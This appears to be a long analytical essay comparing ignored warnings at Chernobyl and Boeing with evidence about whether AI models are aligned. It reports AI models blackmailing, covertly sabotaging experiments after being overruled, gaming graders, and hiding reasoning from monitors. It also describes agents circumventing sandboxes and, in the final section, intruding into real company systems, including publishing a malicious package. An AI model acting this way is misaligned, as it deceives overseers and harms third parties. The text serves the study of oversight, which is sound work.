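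The ministry's own specialists treated the accident as more than a problem with one tube. In May 1976 a commission set up after the accident called for more study of how the reactor would behave if steam formed suddenly, and whether the emergency shutdown system could handle this. The Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. That year the authorities decided to make the reactors more stable by using more enriched fuel and better automatic control, but they did not install the faster shutdown system until after 1986.

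The operators at Leningrad had let the margin fall well below 15 rods before the accident, and the operators at Chernobyl later did similarly. The Shteynberg commission found that the people in charge of RBMK plants never learned the real causes of the Leningrad accident, and INSAG found that the Chernobyl staff did not know what had happened there. The burst channel alone was an ambiguous warning, and the ministry then concealed the analysis that would have made it clearer.

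The 1983 evidence of the rod effect was much less ambiguous, because physicists measured the effect directly while starting up Ignalina's first unit. According to the Shteynberg commission, physicists also found it during the start-up of Chernobyl's unit 4, the reactor that later exploded.

In a letter dated 23 December 1983, the Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown could add reactivity after a routine event such as switching off one of the two turbines. It expected a fuller analysis to reveal other dangerous situations. The proposals that followed were to redesign the rods so that no water remained beneath them, to study how the reactor would behave in accidents with the existing rods, and to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods in the meantime. The Shteynberg commission thought these steps might have prevented the disaster.

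In February 1984 the institute that designed the reactor recommended that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 of the control rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. This was a weak safeguard, since a crew could have obeyed it with a margin of only three to five rods. Even this limit never entered the operating instructions.

INSAG says one reason was apparently that many people believed the conditions in which the rod effect mattered would never occur. They could have checked this belief against their own instructions. The Shteynberg commission described a reactor running at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods, which automatically cuts its power after a fault. About an hour later, xenon could have reduced the margin to below 15 rods at 200 to 300 MW. Shutting the reactor down then could have repeated the events of 26 April, even if the crew had made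 no mistakes.

In 1983 nobody could say how large the effect might become. The designers had not calculated its worst consequences, partly because detailed enough computer models appeared only shortly before the accident. Thiokol's engineers had a similar problem with the O-rings. But nobody at the RBMK institutes seems to have disputed that the effect existed, and the designers disregarded the warning even though the remedies were known and practical.

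The warning hardly reached the operators, so for them it was concealed, whether or not anyone meant to hide it. The designers had told the plants in 1984 that they intended to restrict the withdrawal of rods, but nobody explained to the staff why this mattered. Operators understood the margin as a way to keep power even across the core. Their instructions did not say that it also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work.

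### One sensor and the MCAS software

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose was already high, they produced extra lift that tended to raise it further. Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, explains that Boeing designed MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors in this situation. It worked as follows:

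1. The software read the angle of attack from one of the two sensors on the nose, without comparing it with the other.
2. If the angle was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, the software tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds.
3. If the pilots used their switches to move the tail back, the software stopped. Five seconds later it could start again if the reading was still too high.

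On Lion Air flight 610, the left angle-of-attack sensor read 21 degrees higher than the right. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, and mechanics had installed it the day before the crash. A summary of the *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), describes the faulty sensor as the only source of data for MCAS, a system that Boeing had not disclosed. Because the error persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times.

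The pilots on the previous flight had the same trouble and landed safely after switching off the motor that moves the tail. KNKT found that their entry in the aircraft's log was incomplete and that nobody corrected the fault before the next flight. The pilots recorded disagreements in the speed and altitude readings, which can have several causes, but not that they had needed to switch off the motor. The mechanics therefore had an ambiguous warning, which a fuller entry would have made much clearer.

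### The alert that did not work

The 737 MAX was supposed to show pilots an "AOA DISAGREE" alert if its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for ten seconds. The sensors on the Lion Air aircraft differed by twice that much, but no alert appeared. A software error had made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which most airlines had not bought. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet.

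Boeing discovered the error in August 2017. It decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and planned to fix the error in a software update in 2020. Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the fault and did not tell the airlines or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about it until after the Lion Air crash. It described the alert as supplementary information that pilots did not need in order to fly safely.

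The Indonesian investigators thought the missing alert mattered. If it had appeared, the pilots could have recorded it in the log, and the mechanics would have had a direct reason to check the sensor. The disagreement between the two sensors was hardly ambiguous, since they could not both be right. Boeing concealed the fault in the alert, even if its engineers thought the fault was minor.

### The ten-second reaction

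Boeing thought it could safely rely on one sensor because it expected pilots to recognise a false MCAS activation and counter it in about four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The House committee found that Boeing did not tell the FAA this. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf knew of the result and did not report it.

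The one slow response was strong evidence against treating slow responses as negligible, although it cannot show how often airline crews would be slow. Suppose Boeing had tested five pilots. If one pilot in 1,000 were that slow, the chance of finding at least one among the five would be about 0.5%. If one in five were that slow, the chance would be about 67%, giving a likelihood ratio of about 135. Test pilots are also more experienced than most airline pilots and expect things to go wrong in a simulator. The Indonesian investigators accepted that Boeing's assumptions followed industry guidelines, although the assumptions proved wrong.

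The result left real uncertainty about how common slow responses were, which Boeing could have settled cheaply by testing more pilots. Boeing also should have told the FAA about the result, because the FAA had to decide whether one sensor was enough, but it concealed this warning.

Other evidence suggests that Boeing had a motive for saying little about MCAS. Minutes of a 2013 meeting, which the House committee published, show employees worrying that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more demanding certification and pilot training. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA if it could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing how powerful the system had become. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted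 him.

Some Boeing employees raised the problem internally. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor would leave MCAS vulnerable. Boeing disregarded the question, and a failure of this kind later caused both crashes. AirInsight (2020), summarising the House committee's final report, writes that Boeing inadequately addressed or simply dismissed its employees' concerns about the system.

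### Fifteen more crashes

In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if MCAS was not fixed. They expected the fleet to grow to about 4,800 aircraft. The public did not learn of the estimate until the House committee released it a year later.

Boeing and the FAA had reasons for keeping the aircraft in service. Boeing said pilots could stop an unwanted movement of the tail with an existing procedure, and it was working on new software. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions on this procedure to their flight manuals. The FAA considered the order enough protection until the software was ready.

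The estimate could make a short delay look acceptable. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, the fleet would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, with one crash for every 9,600. The roughly 350 aircraft in service that winter accumulated a little over 90 aircraft-years in the three months between the estimate and the Ethiopian Airlines crash. At the estimated rate, the chance of a crash in that time was about 1%, and the FAA would have expected its order to reduce that chance further.

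But the same estimate put the risk at around 35 times the maximum in the FAA's own guideline for a catastrophic failure. If an aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years is one per 29 million flight hours, while the guideline is no more than about one per billion. The FAA accepted the need for a permanent fix, but it still had to decide how much risk to tolerate until then, and a more precise forecast could not have settled that.

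The forecast may also have been too low. A second crash within about three months had a 1% chance if the estimate was right and about a 10% chance if the true rate was ten times as high, so the crash favoured the higher rate by about ten to one. But on 12 March 2019, two days after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA said that its review had found no systemic performance problems and no basis for grounding the aircraft. It was still waiting for data linking the two crashes, and it grounded the 737 MAX when the data arrived the next day.

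The forecast made the need for action clear, and no one had hidden it from the FAA. The FAA did respond, so "disregarded" is a little harsh, but it is the closest description of a decision to let the 737 MAX keep flying while waiting for a fix. Pilots and passengers bore the risk but could not object to the forecast because they had never seen it.

### What clear evidence could not do

In both cases, clear warnings did not lead to prompt action. Soviet designers left a measured defect in place for more than two years, and the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying even though it had a numerical forecast of further crashes. These cases weaken the argument that ambiguous warnings about AI would be much more dangerous than clear ones. Even if a test exposed a flaw in an AI system just as clearly, its developer might still not delay a release.

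Clear evidence still helped people outside these organisations once they had it. Foreign physicists could infer a missing cause of the Chernobyl explosion because the published figures did not add up. A working alert would have given Lion Air's mechanics a specific part to check, even if they did not understand MCAS or trust Boeing's view of the risk. Outsiders may be unable to identify a problem this way from ambiguous evidence, even when they have all of it. Ambiguity could therefore make dissent easier to override, although this can happen even when the evidence is clear.

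## What evidence is there about whether an AI system is aligned, and why do experts read it differently?

Physicists at the Ignalina plant found the control rod fault by measuring it, but nobody can measure a model's aims that way. Every kind of evidence that developers use instead can make a badly aligned model look good or a fairly well aligned one look bad.

Alignment is hard to assess partly because of what it is. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes a definition from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which applies to particular computations inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. Under this definition, a computation can be misaligned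 even if nobody is able to observe it.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors look for misbehaviour. It also discusses the limits of each approach. One weakness is that models may recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI says its newer models often can, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

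Outsiders are only beginning to check the tests themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend). The study is due to start in early December 2026.

### Staged tests

A staged test puts a model in an invented situation that gives it a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, models read in a fictional company's email that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs.

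In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in new scenarios. In one, the model is the main research agent on a project at an AI lab. It has objected to a planned experiment that it thinks would remove its ability to withdraw consent, and the project lead has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it did so secretly while presenting the work as legitimate. Of the other eleven models, Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs. Open interference was much more common among these eleven. Nine of them blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs, but told the team.

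With so few runs per model, the rates are rough. Using the researchers' method for calculating error bars, 11 covert runs out of 20 are consistent with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, and none out of 20 is consistent with a rate of up to 16%. The bigger problem is that the researchers were looking for failures. They developed this scenario by trying versions of it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Lynch and colleagues warn that a low score for another model may only mean that nobody found the version that would make it fail. The results show that Gemini 3.1 Pro can behave this way, but they give very little idea of how often it would do so in ordinary work.

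People can also watch the same run and disagree about whether the model behaved well. In another scenario, a founder who is closing his startup asks the model to send investors notices with a figure that leaves out a payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices and later removed the payment from the accounts, though it refused to rewrite the board minutes. In a second run, it refused to send the notices. In a third, it sent them, found stronger evidence of fraud, and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. The investors would presumably welcome the warning, but a company that wants its agents to stop when told would count it as a failure. Lynch and colleagues treat it as misaligned because the model went behind its user's back.

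Some specialists doubt that staged tests reveal much about a model's aims. Summerfield and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, made this case against research on scheming in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend.

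Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming to work in the 1970s on whether apes could learn language. Researchers reported impressive exchanges in sign language with chimpanzees. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that it had mostly been copying its teachers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers studying scheming also attribute human motives to their subjects, rely on anecdotes, and lack a theory of scheming that their tests could confirm or refute. They want proper control conditions, meaning versions of a test without the supposed cause of the behaviour.

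Some tests do have such controls. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied OpenAI's o3 model at several points during its training. In one test, they told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its release. In the control, they told it that scoring below the threshold would do so. As training went on, the model wrote increasingly about being evaluated, but only in the version that gave it a reason to do badly. An ape-language sceptic would have trouble explaining that as imitation of the prompt, since the two prompts were nearly identical. The test doesn't establish whether the model would act on such reasoning elsewhere.

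The critique seems strongest against claims about motive. Gemini 3.1 Pro's covert interference needs explaining whether or not the model had a motive, because a lab whose agent behaved that way would draw false conclusions from its experiment. But if the model was only playing a part suggested by an elaborate story, the behaviour may disappear without such a story, whereas if it was protecting something, the behaviour may occur wherever the same conflict does.

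### Written reasoning

A model's chain of thought can help show its motives because it sometimes contains an explicit plan. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe in most detail, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, before interfering, that it would have to act subtly. Apart from role-play, it is hard to find an innocent explanation for that.

Not finding such a plan in a model's written reasoning is much weaker evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In most of these cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had affected the answer.

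A model's written reasoning can be hard to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that during o3's training, terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to whoever might be grading the model, and noticing this took extensive reading by hand. Sometimes the reasoning is also hard to believe. In one of several intrusions by Claude models in 2026, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, although Anthropic later concluded that the model had clear evidence it was on the real internet.

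In the o3 study, the model's behavior appeared to improve with safety training. In a test that tempted it to falsify logs, it misbehaved in 95.2% of runs late in its capability training, before any safety training, and in 0.7% by the time of release. Over the same period, the share of runs in which it reasoned about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Safety training may have taught the model to be honest for its own sake, so that it no longer needed to think about who was watching, or it may have taught the model to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which explanation was right.

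A training accident shows that the second possibility is real. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, so anyone monitoring the chain of thought would have seen a large improvement. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

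The 61% figure could be misleading. If both percentages are shares of all the shortcuts the model took, the share it mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. Open mentions would then have dropped by 28% even if the model had taken as many shortcuts as before, because 63.6 ÷ 88.8 is about 0.72. On this reading, silence explains part of the 61%, and a real fall in shortcuts explains the rest. Someone who had only the 61% figure could not have separated the two.

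Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other developers have found such penalties hard to avoid. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report disclosed a good deal of grading pressure on its models' reasoning. A chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is less reassuring after such pressure, and nobody outside the company would know about the pressure unless the company disclosed it.

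### When a model suspects a test

Researchers also find most of their evidence of test awareness in the written reasoning. During one stretch of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI had not trained it on any alignment tests at that point. The behavior seems to have come from ordinary training to solve hard problems, where working out how a grader will judge an answer can help the model score higher.

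A model can behave very differently when it suspects it is being tested. In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% where it stated that it was in a test. Some other feature of the runs may have affected both what the model stated and how it behaved, but a gap that wide makes it hard to assume that a good test score reflects behaviour outside tests.

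In November 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic said made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

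Anthropic may have taught Mythos 5.2 to respect boundaries everywhere, or the model may respect them only when it suspects a test, which it nearly always does when it is being tested. The results for Claude Opus 5.5 slightly favour the first explanation. That model scored 3.3% in the same sandbox, and Anthropic saw less voiced suspicion in its other recent models than in Mythos 5.2. If Mythos 5.2 respected boundaries only because of the suspicion it voiced, Opus 5.5 should have done worse. However, Opus 5.5 may have been suspicious without writing it down.

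The 96% figure also needs to be read with care, because considering that a scenario might be a test is different from believing it is one. These scenarios were tests, so even a perfectly honest model that reasons well about its situation would notice. The more important question is whether noticing changes what the model does, and the 96% figure cannot show that.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests with how they handled comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose moved its score substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was true and in the other when it was false. The gap between tests and real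 use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. These results suggest that a model that suspects it is being tested may fail because it has misjudged what the test is for, in which case the result will make it look more dangerous than it is.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's covert interference doesn't clearly fit either pattern. The model voiced suspicion in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model, and interfered covertly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion made covert interference more likely, less likely or neither.

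So test awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on the model and what it infers the test is about. This makes it harder for evaluators to correct for than a bias in a known direction. It also lets both optimists and pessimists cite test awareness to support their views whenever a new model scores well.

### Readings of a model's internals

If researchers can't trust what a model says, they can try to examine the network itself. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that looks for a chosen pattern in the numbers passing through the network as it runs. OpenAI already uses probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

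In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognise deception in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. With its threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their test sets. That gives a likelihood ratio of at least 95, as good as the better smoke alarm in the first section. The researchers still thought the probe too weak to be a robust defence.

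Serious deception is probably rare, so most of the probe's alarms would be false. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch about 95 of these and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Somebody would still have to read the flagged responses and interpret the behaviour in them to decide which were deceptive.

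The other difficulty is that the ratio of 95 comes from cases where the researchers already knew which responses were deceptive. The probe may detect deception in general, or only the kind in those test sets. Measuring how well it detects a hidden aim in a new model would require examples of that aim, and researchers who already had such examples would have little need for the probe.

Researchers can also change a model's internals and observe how its behaviour changes. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes internal patterns connected with recognising artificial scenarios. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The worrying interpretation is that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. But interfering with a network can also degrade it in ways unrelated to test awareness, which might explain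 some of the extra misbehaviour.

### Records from training and use

Observing a model in real work avoids some of these problems because the situations are genuine. If the model suspects a test, it is mistaken. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in only about 0.01% of conversations.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes staff's use of an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them to a public website. The model's sandbox blocked the submission. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and submitted the results. OpenAI's pre-release tests had not caught this kind of behaviour.

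OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards by the time it published its account several weeks later.

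A fairly innocent explanation for the submission is that the model had conflicting instructions, its memory for instructions faded over long tasks, and it followed the wrong one too persistently. Better training seems to have helped, as this explanation would predict. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing and for publishing the details, but he finds the behaviour more worrying. He considers it the most classic alignment failure of all when a model gets round restrictions whenever it can to finish a task, although the user obviously would not want that. He and OpenAI agree on what the model did but differ on whether OpenAI has fixed the problem or only its most visible symptoms.

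The number of such records is also difficult to interpret. In September 2026, OpenAI released six reports alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, covering unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. A competitor that had released none might have better models, or might not have looked for such behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring shows how much the number of problems found can depend on the search method. In tests of its system, a second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but Mowshowitz points out that in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. Staff read about 50 flagged sessions a week by hand and could not keep up without some filter of this kind.

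When people test a model also matters. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testers have usually seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. Some of the most serious risks may arise earlier, while the developer is already using the model for its own work.

### Audits of deliberately flawed models

None of the evidence so far is enough to work out a likelihood ratio. That requires knowing how often a method raises the alarm when the danger is real, and nobody knows whether the danger is real in ordinary models. Researchers can get round this by deliberately building a flaw into a model and seeing whether other people can find it.

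In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the automated system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

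These results are encouraging about what auditors can do with full access, but rather discouraging about what anyone can learn from the outside. There were only three successes, though, and all involved a single flaw that people had planted. A flaw that arises on its own in training might be weaker or more scattered, and the auditors would not know there was anything to find.

In a newer experiment, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores, to see how far the habit would spread. The resulting model's good behaviour depended on context. According to Mowshowitz, when the model had some idea of a grader or a reward, it more often maximised its score by any means available, including ones it had not been specifically trained on, though it still sometimes declined to cheat. When there was no sign of a grader, it still looked well aligned. It also cheated much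 less on an impossible coding task when researchers presented the task as a test for cheating, but this framing made little difference to the model before the training.

This result can reassure people who worry that narrow flaws spread, because a strong tendency to cheat did not make the model generally malicious. But the model, which researchers knew was flawed, also behaved better when told they were testing for the flaw, so a good score on an announced test would provide no reassurance about a model like that.

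### Anthropic's rating and METR's review

In August 2026 Anthropic had to weigh all these kinds of evidence together. Its report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", where its previous rating had been "very low". The rating covered its models as of 15 July, including one for internal use only. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, and Mowshowitz went through them one by one:

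| Anthropic's claim | Mowshowitz's response |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Probably true for now |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Reasonable, if it means only active catastrophic harm |
| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Agrees, but has doubts about the arguments |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in particular contexts is low | Probably true, but the arguments are weak |
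| 5. Safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Doubts several of the arguments |
| 6. They are somewhat likely to do so for unknown, widespread misalignment | Disagrees, since nobody would have detected it |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Disagrees |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | His guess too, but not obvious |

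Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if the first were false. Its evidence for the first claim is that its models do badly in tests of covert capabilities, which include reasoning without writing it down, keeping secrets and misbehaving only at well-chosen moments. But a model that was good at concealment might also recognise the tests and hide its skill. The report lists this possibility among its limitations, along with the chance that test awareness is more common than Anthropic believes and the chance that dangerous tendencies could appear suddenly as models grow.

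Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a risk rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain, and it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It also concluded that its February rating should have been "low". Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium". Some of that disagreement may be about words, since the report does not attach numbers to these labels. But he also wrote that the arguments were weaker than he had expected, which left him slightly less confident that the risk was low.

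METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

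METR describes the review as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The agreement on the rating therefore hid a disagreement about the evidence. A method that would report "low" whether the true risk was low or high has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means its report is not evidence either way. METR's doubt about detection comes close to this criticism. METR based its own confidence on the limits of what the models could do. In a companion November review of the risk that AI will speed up its own development, METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

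### Three views of current models

Specialists who follow all this evidence still reach very different conclusions. Summerfield and colleagues doubt that the behaviour others call scheming is much more likely to come from a scheming model than from a harmless one. They think a harmless model could easily produce it, given a suggestive enough story. They could therefore accept every transcript that Lynch and colleagues published and still regard the question of scheming as open.

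Evan Hubinger, who works on testing alignment at Anthropic, takes the staged tests more seriously but is not very worried by today's models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most of them pretty well aligned, despite certain issues. He expects the difficulty to come later, when people have to supervise systems smarter than they are and developers train models on long real-world tasks in which gaining power is a useful step towards almost any goal. On this view, the good behaviour of current models is genuine but offers little reassurance about later ones.

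Others are already alarmed by current models. The Redwood Research essay from April 2026 judged them to be fairly misaligned because they oversold unfinished work, and *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* counts at least three separate high-profile failures in that company's alignment training. The first was a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update. People at the companies are worried too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath, whom Mowshowitz quotes, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI had paused training of one model for two weeks and kept a larger run on hold.

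Experts who are alarmed and those who are fairly relaxed agree on many of the facts, including that current models cheat on tasks, overstate their results and sometimes get round restrictions. Hubinger's view makes most sense if these are ordinary training errors that developers can find and correct, and that have little to do with the dangers he expects later. The alarmed experts expect the same training pressures to produce more such failures in models that are better at hiding them, and expect corrections to remove mainly the failures people can see. Google's accident supports the last point, because the penalty suppressed mentions of shortcuts more effectively than it suppressed the shortcuts. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model gives some support to the more relaxed view, because training the model to remember its instructions improved how it behaved.

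A decisive test would have to distinguish a corrected model from one that has learned to look corrected. Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. METR's reason for accepting "low" avoids this problem because it depends on what the models can do, not on what they are trying to do, but it will no longer hold once the models are capable enough.

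## How did the same AI incidents come to be explained in two different ways?

In 2026 Anthropic gave two explanations of the same intrusions by its Claude models. On 30 July it blamed the intrusions mainly on a badly configured test. On 9 September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its record of what the models did had hardly changed between the two dates, but it had run experiments on that record that should give different results for an honest mistake than for one made because it was convenient.

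### The exercises

The intrusions happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. These exercises test hacking skill by asking a model to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag, from a fictional organisation's computers. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had a live connection. The prompts set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

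Anthropic began checking its records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a search of 141,006 test runs, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it found three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find its flag, came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and took user data from it. This happened in four separate runs.
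- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated company's system.

### The July explanation

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). One reason was that the prompt had given the models false information. Another was that people who design such exercises often add realistic details, so a target that looks real may still be fake. Anthropic also pointed out that in their chains of thought, the models mostly described what they found as part of the exercise, that they stuck to their assigned task, and that they reached the internet through an open connection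 without having to break out. The research model, the newest of the three, also stopped once it recognised that its target was real, which Anthropic took as a reason for cautious optimism.

The July account included some contrary evidence. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then returned to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged the environment. Anthropic thought the model went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. Anthropic also warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

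The July explanation relied too heavily on what the models wrote. A model that had found a convenient excuse to carry on might write that it was in a simulation just as often as one that was honestly mistaken. The claim would then have a likelihood ratio near 1, so it would barely help distinguish the two cases.

By 31 August, Anthropic had added two alignment problems to the operational one (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026), but it still could not say whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that they were on the real internet. Two days later Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive asking for the results of the company's follow-up experiments. Casar called it troubling that a model could reach a correct conclusion and then reason its way past it, and objected that nobody outside the company could check its assurances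 without the logs.

A week later, Anthropic published the results in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It still thought the intrusions would not have happened if the test environment had been sealed. The open connection explained how the models could reach real systems but not why they attacked them, which the new assessment examined.

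### Asking the model about its own evidence

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described what it was seeing as real only about 1% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the model could recognise the evidence but that its situation had biased its interpretation.

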